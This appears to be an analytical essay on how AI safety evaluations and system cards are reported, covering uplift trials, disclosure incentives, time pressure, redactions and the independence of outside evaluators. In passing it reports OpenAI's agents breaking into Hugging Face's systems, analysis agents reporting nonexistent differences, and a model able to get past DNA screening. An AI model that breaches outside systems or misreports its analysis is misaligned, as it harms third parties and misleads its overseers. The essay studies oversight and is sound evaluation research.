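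A much better argument for the Los Alamos team is how many people and how much time a large enough trial would take. The success rate in Hong and colleagues' comparison group was 6.6%. By the usual formula, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the 0.05 significance level that Hong and colleagues used. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter level of 0.005 for new claims about AI, which would require nearly 700 people in each group. Few organisations could give 1,400 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, and the models would be obsolete by the end. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that some teams will find its guidelines demanding, and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

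Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for choosing a sample size without a power calculation. If a determined attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest at least 100 people in the AI group, so that the study can detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But if each person has a 1% chance of success, a study with 100 people in that group would still have no successes there about 37% of the time.

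A small study can report an estimate and its uncertainty without claiming to have tested anything. For the first attempts at Los Alamos, a 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from about 16 percentage points worse to 73 points better. The guidelines call for this kind of interval, and the team could easily have included it. Doing so would also have met McCaslin and colleagues' request that uplift studies make clear what they are too small to show. The team does state in the paper that the study lacked the statistical power to produce significant results, but many readers will remember the raw counts of three out of five against one out of five.

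### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

Some failures would bias a study of any size. METR encountered one when it tried to repeat its early 2025 experiment on whether AI speeds up experienced developers. The question matters for safety because faster programming could accelerate AI research. In the first experiment, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer.

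The second study began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from their own projects. Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that the data had become unreliable and that it was changing the design.

The main reason was that more developers refused to take part, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer admitted avoiding problems that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

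For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, for an average of 30%. If she submits only the six, the measured saving will be 10%. A thousand developers who behaved like her would give a very precise estimate, but it would still be 10% instead of 30%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

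METR published the estimates anyway. The ten developers who had returned from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR explains that the missing developers and tasks are probably those for which AI helps most, so the true saving is likely larger, though it can't tell by how much. Without that explanation, a reader who saw only the second figure might conclude that AI hardly helps. METR believes developers are now faster partly because of conversations with participants, but its own earlier work found that developers' estimates of their speed can be quite unreliable.

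The alternatives METR is considering have their own drawbacks. Shorter, better-paid experiments might keep more people in the study. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing their own, but would move the study further from their real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would prevent some of the task selection but, as METR concedes, would make it even harder to recruit people who dislike working without AI.

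### Studies that never start

A researcher who expects this much trouble may choose a different kind of study. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about what keeps them from working with human participants. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Worries about careers and publication averaged only about 1, although they strongly affected a few individuals.

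Interviewees described obstacles that can end a study with people before it produces any data. One researcher had a complete proposal for an experiment on how people work with AI, which would have cost about $300,000, but had to drop it after losing a grant. Another interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000. The same interviewee described a colleague who, after large studies with people, wanted to go back to benchmarks because they take only a few months. Some junior researchers had supervisors who opposed studies with people. One who did recruit people had to start again several times because of fraudulent applicants.

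None of this would appear in a system card, and it isn't selective reporting, since there are no results to hide. But if benchmarks are cheap and studies with people are expensive, most of the published evidence will be benchmark results even if every team reports everything it does.

Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", meaning adding participants to a study to make it appear valid. Requiring an uplift study in every safety report could encourage this, because a developer could comply by testing ten people and reporting no uncertainty interval. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and their interviewees were probably already sympathetic to research with participants. Their findings are better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how many studies each one has prevented.

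### How far the comparison with fieldwork goes

Fieldworkers and people who run uplift studies both depend on others who can refuse. The developers who turned METR down are like the prisoners in the earlier example, since in both cases those who remain differ from those who are missing. Much of what went wrong is also known only to the people who did the work, so Paskov and colleagues, like Pollard, had to ask them. Neither could reach those who were unable or unwilling to talk.

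The comparison is weaker for plans. A field researcher often can't know in advance whom she will meet, and changing direction may be a sign that she is learning something. A trial team can preregister its plan, which lets readers see that a threshold moved and ask why. Refusals are also more useful in fieldwork. A police force that bars a researcher reveals something about itself that she can write about. When a programmer declines to work without AI, the experiment mostly loses data, although METR could use the refusals to judge which way its estimate was biased.

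The reasons for confidentiality differ as well. A fieldworker may have to protect an informant from violence or arrest, and sometimes has to protect herself. Uplift researchers also owe their participants privacy, but the three studies that Paskov and colleagues expect to stay unpublished are being held back for commercial or security reasons. Those reasons might justify removing a laboratory method from a report, but they are a weaker reason to omit the number of participants who dropped out.

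Most safety evaluations involve no participants, and the comparison with fieldwork helps developers least in those cases. A developer that abandons a benchmark halfway through will usually still have the logs, while a fieldworker may have only her memory of an interview that fell through.

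## Why do developers and evaluators leave difficulties out?

A developer that has kept the logs of an abandoned test could describe what went wrong in a paragraph. But readers often don't know that an AI test was abandoned, so they may not suspect anything if the developer leaves it out. Economists argue that a company should want to disclose problems because readers will think the worst if it stays silent, but this applies only when readers know the company has something to report.

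### Why silence should not pay

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. He can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards, but he can keep quiet or tell only part of the truth. If he says a box holds at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, if he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, so a seller with even one apple does better by revealing it.

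*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot falsify it. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, so he gains nothing by withholding it.

The same reasoning would apply to a safety test that 100 developers have run, if readers know that all of them ran it. Suppose the results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, where higher is better. If readers assume that an unpublished result is average, at 0.5, every developer above 0.5 will publish. The remaining results then average 0.25, and once readers realise this, every developer above 0.25 will publish too. The threshold then falls to 0.125, and this process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst result stays hidden.

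Grossman assumes that the seller will never deal with the same buyers again, which gives the seller the greatest temptation to mislead them. A company that releases several models a year should have more reason to be open. Grossman's other assumptions, that buyers know the seller has the information and can check what he tells them, are harder to meet. Buyers can't check a developer's claim to have tested a model thoroughly, just as they couldn't check the claim in Grossman's example of a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Milgrom points out that his own model assumes even more, because it lets buyers verify a salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows.

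### When readers can't tell whether there was a test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that they could release without harming the business. One of his answers, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises it, is that a manager may have no information at all. A manager with bad news can then pretend to have no information, and unraveling fails because nobody can prove that they have nothing to report.

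Suppose each developer has a result with probability p, and readers know p but can't tell which developers have one. Let t be the result that readers assume when a developer is silent. Developers will publish results above t and hide results below it. *The Kind of Silence* (2022), which applies Dye's model to financial markets, determines t by requiring it to equal the average result that readers should expect from those who stay silent.

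There are two groups of silent developers. A share 1 − p of all developers have no result, and readers expect that these would have averaged 0.5. A share p × t have a result below t and are hiding it, and their results average t/2. The overall average is therefore

t = [(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

Multiplying out gives p·t² + 2(1 − p)·t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

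If p is 0.5, the square root is about 0.71, and t is 0.71/1.71, or about 0.41. If p is 0.9, t is about 0.24. The table gives the outcome for 100 developers.

| Chance of having a result (p) | Developers hide results below | Have no result | Hide a result | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 10 | 22 | 68 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 1 | 9 | 90 |

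If half of developers run tests (p = 0.5), the published results average 0.71, while all results, published or not, average 0.5. About 29% of the developers who publish nothing are hiding a result, and that share rises to 68% if 90% of developers run tests (p = 0.9). *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) describes the general effect, which is that silence becomes more suspicious as testing becomes more common.

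The number of hidden results hardly changes between those two rows, though, because more developers have results, and so more bad ones to hide, which offsets the lower threshold. Getting more companies to run a test would therefore do little to reduce concealment until nearly all of them ran it and readers knew it.

Grossman, Milgrom and Dye wrote about sellers and company managers, so applying their models to AI tests is an inference. The models suggest that developers will be most open about well-known tests they reported for earlier models, because readers would notice a gap, and least open about private tests unknown to outsiders. Anthropic's decision to explain why it left out the airline score from τ²-bench fits the prediction about well-known tests, but outsiders cannot check the one about private tests.

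A developer in this model might also have a reason to report a failed method. If its test really broke down, it has no result to hide, but with p at 0.5, readers treat its silence as a result of 0.41. They would assume 0.5 if they knew it had no result. Announcing the failure isn't enough, since a developer with an alarming result could announce the same thing. Logs or an outside evaluator's confirmation would be more convincing. If every developer without a result could prove it, readers would again take silence to mean a bad result, and unraveling would resume.

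Real system cards differ from the model in at least two ways. A high score on a test of hacking ability may attract customers but alarm safety researchers, so which score is better depends on the reader. Developers also run many tests and can choose to publish only some of them. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes a model in which each piece of evidence is either good or bad and the sender may reveal any selection. A developer that passed five tests out of eight could then publish only the five passes and look the same as one that ran five tests and passed them all.

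Even an honest summary has room for only a few results. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one he heard. A reader of a system card could discount unreported results in the same way, but only if the card stated how many tests there were.

Publishing may also have drawbacks, such as legal fees or unwelcome attention. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) cites earlier work in which such drawbacks prevent full disclosure even when everyone knows that the sender is informed. If they reduce the value of publishing by 0.1 on the scale above, a result of t is worth t − 0.1 to the developer when published and t/2 when hidden. The two are equal at t = 0.2, so developers would hide everything below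 that.

### Are readers suspicious enough?

All of these calculations depend on readers drawing the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it. The other player guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first player earned more when the guess was higher. The first player couldn't lie, and both players knew that the first had seen the number, so unraveling should be complete.

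In a disclosure game, players revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and those who withheld had a good idea of how the guessers would react. Many guessers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld, unless they received repeated feedback.

The effect on disclosure could be large. If p is 0.9 and readers treat silence as an average result, developers will hide every result below 0.5, instead of only those below 0.24. Forty-five of the 100 developers would then be hiding a result, compared with 22 if readers were properly suspicious. Readers of system cards also get little of the feedback that helped participants in the laboratory, because withheld results usually stay withheld. But some of these readers are specialists, who may be warier than the participants in an experiment.

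### Short testing periods and competition

In the model, silence is a calculated choice, but people may also leave things out because they are in a hurry. McCaslin and colleagues say that companies usually write their reports on tight commercial schedules, and that in-house teams and outside evaluators test under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely. Part of their evidence comes from press reports.

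Some of those reports are based on what staff told journalists. In July 2024, Pranshu Verma and two colleagues at the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week before launch. One unnamed person told them, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days to do work that had once taken months. A person who had tested GPT-4 told her that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient.

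Both accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, and both concern one company. OpenAI's reply is also plausible, since a program can run thousands of questions in an afternoon. But automation helps least with the problem the GPT-4 tester described, in which people found a danger only because they had time to keep looking.

Better evidence comes from organisations that admit to time pressure in their own reports. Anthropic disclosed in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 that hurried staff had used the model to repair the software used to test it. Outside evaluators have published similar limits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two investigations in which evaluators worked inside a developer's offices. METR had one person at Anthropic for three weeks, testing some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. METR and the research group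 Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The evaluators couldn't question the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

These admissions show that evaluators work under severe limits, but not that haste causes omissions, since METR disclosed its limits despite being rushed. If haste does contribute, the most likely reason is that an account of an abandoned test is easy to drop as a deadline approaches, because the release can go ahead without it and few readers will ask for it. This is conjecture, and only someone inside a company could confirm it.

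Companies also compete on test results, so they have a reason to report only the flattering ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If a company submits many versions and publishes only the best score, that score reflects luck as well as skill. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the paper. McCaslin and colleagues cite the study and treat this kind of selection as a possible future problem for safety tests, without claiming that any developer has been caught doing it there.

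Some employees see a broader commercial motive. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that broad confidentiality agreements kept employees from voicing concerns in public. Their inside knowledge gives their view weight, but they don't identify a particular test that a company left out for commercial reasons.

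### Legal risk and criticism

A written account of a failed safeguard could also end up in court. Charnock and colleagues warn that outside evaluators may hold information that a court can force them to hand over. They cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a report it had commissioned from a security consultant about a data breach. An evaluator inside an AI company might likewise find that a monitoring system had missed unauthorised activity after the company had assured the public that the system worked.

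The Capital One order shows that companies in general face this danger. No comparable case is cited for an AI evaluation, so it is conjecture that lawyers have persuaded a developer to remove a limitation from a system card. Silence is also legally risky, because a company that knew of a fault may look worse in court if it didn't disclose it. Which risk a company considers greater probably depends on whether it expects anyone to find out about the fault.

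Charnock and colleagues also argue that voluntary scrutiny can expose well-intentioned companies to reputational and legal harm while protecting those that refuse to take part. They expect this to make some developers less willing to let evaluators in, or more likely to restrict what evaluators can see. They argue from incentives and present no data on how developers have behaved, but critics' choice of targets supports the argument somewhat. Reed and his co-authors gave no failing marks to companies that had published almost nothing. Simula's long list of complaints about Anthropic was possible only because Anthropic had published 319 pages.

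However, developers may also have reasons to disclose difficulties. Companies can be criticised for writing too little, as OpenAI was when Mowshowitz called its GPT-5.5 card "stingy". Anthropic has kept publishing long cards even after reviewers used earlier ones against it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer may gain credit for accepting independent scrutiny and showing how it fixes the problems evaluators find.

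A reputation for openness can also tempt a developer to hide a low result, because the more candid it seems, the less it loses by staying silent. In *The Kind of Silence*, managers hide bad news only some of the time, and investors know roughly how often. Suppose p is 0.9 and readers believe that a developer hides low results half the time and publishes everything the rest of the time. By the same method as before, they should treat its silence as equivalent to a result of about 0.30, compared with 0.24 for a developer that always hides low results.

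Outside evaluators might soften their findings to keep their access, since they usually need the developer's permission to test the next model. Some also work under contracts that let the developer review a report before publication. That evaluators soften their findings for this reason is conjecture too, and Staufer and colleagues' scores are some evidence against it for methods, since the outside evaluators in their sample tended to discuss limitations more fully than developers did.

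### The reasons developers give

Developers sometimes explain their omissions. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before publishing its model card. A Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in the same period, and a spokesperson said the model was not a frontier one.

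Both reasons have some merit. Tests on an experimental version may be out of date by the time the final version is ready, and readers would learn little from a full set of dangerous-capability tests on a model weaker than its predecessors. But people could already use the experimental Gemini, so any risks to them had already begun. Readers also need at least the results that place a model behind earlier ones before they can accept that it isn't at the frontier.

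A developer might also reasonably leave out a broken test because its score is wrong. If the answer key is wrong on a quarter of the questions, a headline about the score could mislead more people than a footnote about the errors would inform. This is a good reason to withhold the score, but not to hide that the test failed. Anthropic gave no score for Subversion Strategy but disclosed that the test had not worked.

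Length is another legitimate concern. A developer may routinely discard hundreds of prompts and settings while building a test, and describing each one would make the few failures that matter hard to find. But length is a better reason to summarise failures than to omit them, because a short entry for each abandoned test and a count of the settings tried would take up little space.

Some details may be dangerous to publish or valuable to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues take the risk of helping competitors seriously, because evaluators who work inside a company may learn how its engineers solve problems as well as what its documents contain. These risks could explain why a card leaves out the questions in a biological weapons test, but they are a poor explanation for leaving out the sample size.

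### How researchers think about limitations

The people who write these reports are often machine-learning researchers, and they bring their field's habits with them. In *REAL ML* (2022), a three-stage interview and survey study of 30 researchers in machine learning and related fields, Jessie Smith and colleagues found that the field lacks well-developed norms for disclosing limitations. Researchers had trouble recognising the limitations of their own work, describing them and thinking through their consequences. Some feared that reviewers would reject a paper for admitting a limitation.

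Smith and colleagues used what they learned to design guided activities that take researchers through the choices made in a project and ask what each one might have affected. These activities could help people who write safety reports give more specific caveats than the general ones Staufer and colleagues found. They can't remove the fear of rejection, though, and Smith and colleagues concluded that overcoming the cultural obstacles would require the whole field to change its norms.

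NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has tried to change the incentive by asking authors about limitations in its checklist and promising to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about them. In a 2024 paper, *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Florian Karl and colleagues argued that the field also gives too much weight to better performance when deciding what to publish, so other researchers don't learn which methods failed. The paper argues for new norms but doesn't measure how many negative results go unpublished.

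A sample of thirty volunteers can show what kinds of obstacles exist but not how common each one is. Academic publishing also differs from writing a system card, which doesn't need to be accepted by a conference. Researchers at a company may worry more about a manager, a lawyer or a launch date than about rejection. In both settings, limitations can be hard to recognise, so some are left out without any intent to conceal them. A good template may prevent more of these omissions than a threat of punishment would.

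### What the antidepressant trials revealed

Nobody knows how many AI safety tests go unreported, but researchers have been able to count unreported trials for some drugs. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial plans in advance and the results afterwards, favourable or not. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with what had appeared in medical journals.

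| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journals reported 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) seemed positive. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. The journals also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than they were, with a range of 11% to 69% for individual drugs. Each drug still worked better than a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all of its trials, so selective publication exaggerated a real benefit.

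Counting only unpublished trials would miss the 11 that were published as if positive. Readers could not tell from those articles that the FDA had reached a different conclusion. Turner and colleagues measured the bias but couldn't determine whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

Reporting seems to have improved since. When Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 for four newer antidepressants, seven of the 15 trials that the FDA had not judged positive were reported that way in journals. Public registration of trials had become standard by then and may be part of the reason, but four drugs are too few to isolate its effect.

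These percentages don't carry over to AI. A drug trial is expensive and takes months or years, so companies run few of them, and each has a clear beginning and end. An AI developer can run a benchmark on dozens of versions of a model in a week, then change a prompt and run it again. Anyone calculating what share of tests went unpublished would first have to decide whether to count those runs as one test or many.

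The larger obstacle is that no regulator holds an equivalent record for AI. Developers don't have to register each safety evaluation before running it and then submit every result, so outsiders have nothing to compare a system card with. Turner and colleagues could identify the 22 unpublished trials because the FDA already had them on file. Most of the equivalent evidence for AI is in developers' own logs. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators working inside a company would be better able to notice omissions, because they could compare what the developer tells them with what they see in practice.

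## What may be withheld, and who checks it?

Evaluators who work inside a company will see some things they can't publish. Leaving those out can protect the public or only the company, and a reader who finds a gap in a report usually can't tell which.

Developers and evaluators broadly accept four reasons for withholding a detail. It could help someone cause harm, spoil a test for later models, reveal a trade secret, or expose personal information. In each case, they can usually publish something useful instead.

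### What to publish instead

Some tests contain questions and answers that would teach readers to make a weapon or attack a computer network. In the post that ISED published, the Canadian AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to keep this material private but describe how they created and checked it, perhaps with made-up examples. It urges more caution about jailbreaks, because a reader might work out the prompts from a description of the test.

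An evaluator can still publish a lot under these limits. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio (2026) says that its virology test has 322 questions and describes what they cover and how the model compared with human experts. For a protein design test, an appendix lists all nine tasks, the tools the model had and how SecureBio scored each answer, but doesn't name the protein. Where SecureBio quotes one of the model's replies, it replaces the dangerous goal and the correct answers with descriptions in brackets.

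Harmless questions may need to stay private too, because published ones can end up in the training data of later models. ISED's post recommends keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the public and private questions. Suppose a benchmark's creators publish 300 questions, chosen at random, and keep 100 private. If a model gets 80% of the public questions right and 60% of the private ones, the 20-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the model has probably trained on the public questions or similar ones. With only 20 private questions, the standard error would be about 11 points, and the same gap could be due to chance.

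Keeping more questions private makes this check stronger but leaves outsiders fewer questions to examine for mistakes. The institute considers how large the private share should be an open question. It thinks only a large share would reduce contamination much, because developers can use the public questions to generate similar ones for training.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites details about computing and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. Developers can often replace a secret number with a comparison. For example, a developer that won't reveal how much computing time a test used could still state that the new model had twice as much as the old one, which would help readers compare the two models' scores.

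Personal data can appear in participants' chat logs or in staff messages that an evaluator reads. Researchers can remove the names and still publish how many people took part, how many dropped out and how each participant did. The Los Alamos team listed every participant's result without names, although a colleague might guess whose result was whose in a group of ten.

### Who sees the rest

The Canadian institute recommends deciding separately what to share with each of three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can receive more sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need all the details of a weakness to fix it.

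Suppose an evaluator finds a jailbreak that works in 30 of 50 attempts. It could publish those two numbers and the general type of harm. A government institute could also receive the model's answers, so that its experts can judge whether the answers are dangerous. The developer would also need the exact prompts.

When a developer withholds details for security reasons, the public still has to trust that someone has checked them. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, therefore calls for an attestation from an independent party.

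More specific attestations are more useful. For example, an outside biologist could have read the 33 private questions on biological weapons behind Anthropic's 2025 card and reported how many required planning, without publishing any of the questions.

METR has done similar work on an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. It read the unredacted version, including a small amount of text that the company intended to remove, and agreed with the company's assessment. When a reader asked about redactions in METR's own 2025 report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato replied for METR that it had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. He added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions. The list is more useful than that assurance alone, because a reader who cares about the checklist now knows that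 part of it is missing.

### Can safety be a pretext?

A developer with weak evidence might claim that it can't publish the details for security reasons. This secrecy would hide flaws such as a biological test with only ten badly written questions.

Attestation deals with much of this objection if the independent party has the right expertise and is free to call the evidence weak. SecureBio's reports also count against it, because they contain so much about dangerous tests that a developer would struggle to argue that it can publish nothing about its own.

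The objection is harder to answer when the reason for withholding something is commercial. Outside experts can judge whether a question would help someone make a weapon, but they depend largely on the company to tell them what would help a competitor. The same fact can matter for both safety and business. How a company trained a model may be both a valuable secret and the best evidence of whether the model learned to hide its reasoning. In *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, a person familiar with talks between AI companies and evaluators said this overlap causes disputes and redactions. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets.

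That is a good reason to treat "commercially sensitive" as a weaker justification for redaction than "dangerous", and to have someone other than the company judge whether each redaction is necessary. It doesn't show that either company wanted to hide weak evidence.

### How an evaluator's terms shape its report

The first limit on what an evaluator can report is what it could test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time. Access to the model ranges from sending it prompts and reading its answers to examining its internal workings and training it further. They warn that limited access can lead evaluators to miss dangerous abilities.

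When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, OpenAI had switched off its content filters, but the model still refused many of the protein-design tasks, so SecureBio could draw few conclusions from them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio could report that the model could get past DNA screening only because it also had a version without trained refusals.

Evaluators need time to fix faulty tests and run them again. UK AISI and Apollo Research had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, and three of its experts spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model by hand. SecureBio disclosed that it had not systematically tested whether jailbreaks could defeat the safeguards.

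Two reports by METR disclose more about the evaluator's terms. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents at four companies could start running on their own without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) resulted from METR's work with Redwood Research at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

| Term | SecureBio on GPT-5.5 | METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
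|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Two pre-release versions, content filters off | Each company's most capable internal models, plus non-public information | About 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 of their messages and files |
| Time | 8 days | Assessment window of one month | 6 days on site |
| Developer's control over the text | Not stated | No approval of the report, but could redact its own non-public information | Could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
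| Payment | Not stated | None | None, but about $400,000 in free use of models |

SecureBio's report doesn't mention payment, confidentiality or any review by OpenAI. A reader can't tell whether there were no such terms or SecureBio left them out. SecureBio disclosed more about its independence in its summary for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

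METR takes no money for risk assessments, but free use of a company's models also has value. METR states on its website that it uses this access for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator that fell out with a developer might therefore lose access it relies on for other work, as well as the chance to test the developer's next model. Because METR disclosed the $400,000, readers can take this into account.

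### The Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR used this material to write the public report.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before publication and made minor edits after they commented. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval, so this arrangement gave it more independence.

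But any company could leave the pilot silently before approving the release of its information. Suppose six companies had joined and two had left after reading worrying private reports. The public report could be accurate about the remaining four and still make the industry look safer than it was. Nothing suggests that this happened, but under the pilot's terms, readers would not have known if it had.

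The companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR marked a redaction only if it considered the redacted information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledges was subjective. It admits that unmarked redactions removed a number of interesting supporting details from the report.

METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This statement is useful, but it covers only the questions METR was trying to answer. A reader who wanted to compare how the companies monitor their agents might need a detail that METR considered unimportant. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.

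METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its decision to offer the silent exit and made it slower to object to redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful author might drop such claims, so its reluctance to challenge redactions seems more worrying. METR stands by its conclusions, but its account is direct evidence that an evaluator's need for access can affect what it publishes.

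### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had more control over the report on the Hugging Face attack. METR quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in its private report. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. It put the paraphrases in curly brackets so readers can see which words are the agents' own. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the main model involved. METR made further changes to the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented.

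The agreement also limited what the investigators could examine. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the investigators saw were from its last week. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short account by the Redwood researcher who took part, lists what the investigation did not assess: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The investigators did not see OpenAI's separate report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims. Readers who heard only that there was an independent investigation might assume it covered all of this.

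OpenAI and the investigators had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions from their first draft and then to fill gaps they had noted in the second. This suggests that stating a limitation can help to remove it. Even after the third visit, METR estimated that its records covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board they used to coordinate. OpenAI, not an independent party, attested that the records were unredacted, though METR saw no sign of redaction.

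The AI agents that did much of the analysis produced well over a thousand pages, and METR could check only parts of them. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but could not rule them out.

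METR knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and this influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

### Narrower rights to redact

In their September 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers much less control. A developer would have a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions of sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected its conclusions. The two sides could publish any remaining disagreement alongside the findings.

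They cite similar limits from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He would let a company redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

Suppose a model refused only 60 of 100 dangerous requests. Under these rules, the developer could remove the wording of the requests but not the two numbers. Commercial information would again be the hard case, because the developer could lose customers if the 60% figure were published, and a broad reading of "commercially sensitive" might let it withhold the figure. The evaluator's control over the final text therefore matters more than the list of permitted reasons.

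Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter, covering the evidence, the limitations and any recommendations that the developer has not yet addressed. They warn that merely announcing a review can create a false sense of security. A clause letting the developer block publication might persuade more companies to take part, but readers would then learn little more than that a review had happened.

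Their proposal relies on the evaluator to judge which redactions matter, as METR did. Marking every redaction and giving the reason beside it would reduce that reliance, since readers could at least see how many redactions there were.

Developers have other worries besides unflattering findings. Evaluators on site may overhear discussions of unrelated projects, and might later take a job with a competitor. Hosting them takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. They also caution that giving a developer too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine the evaluators' independence.

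### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

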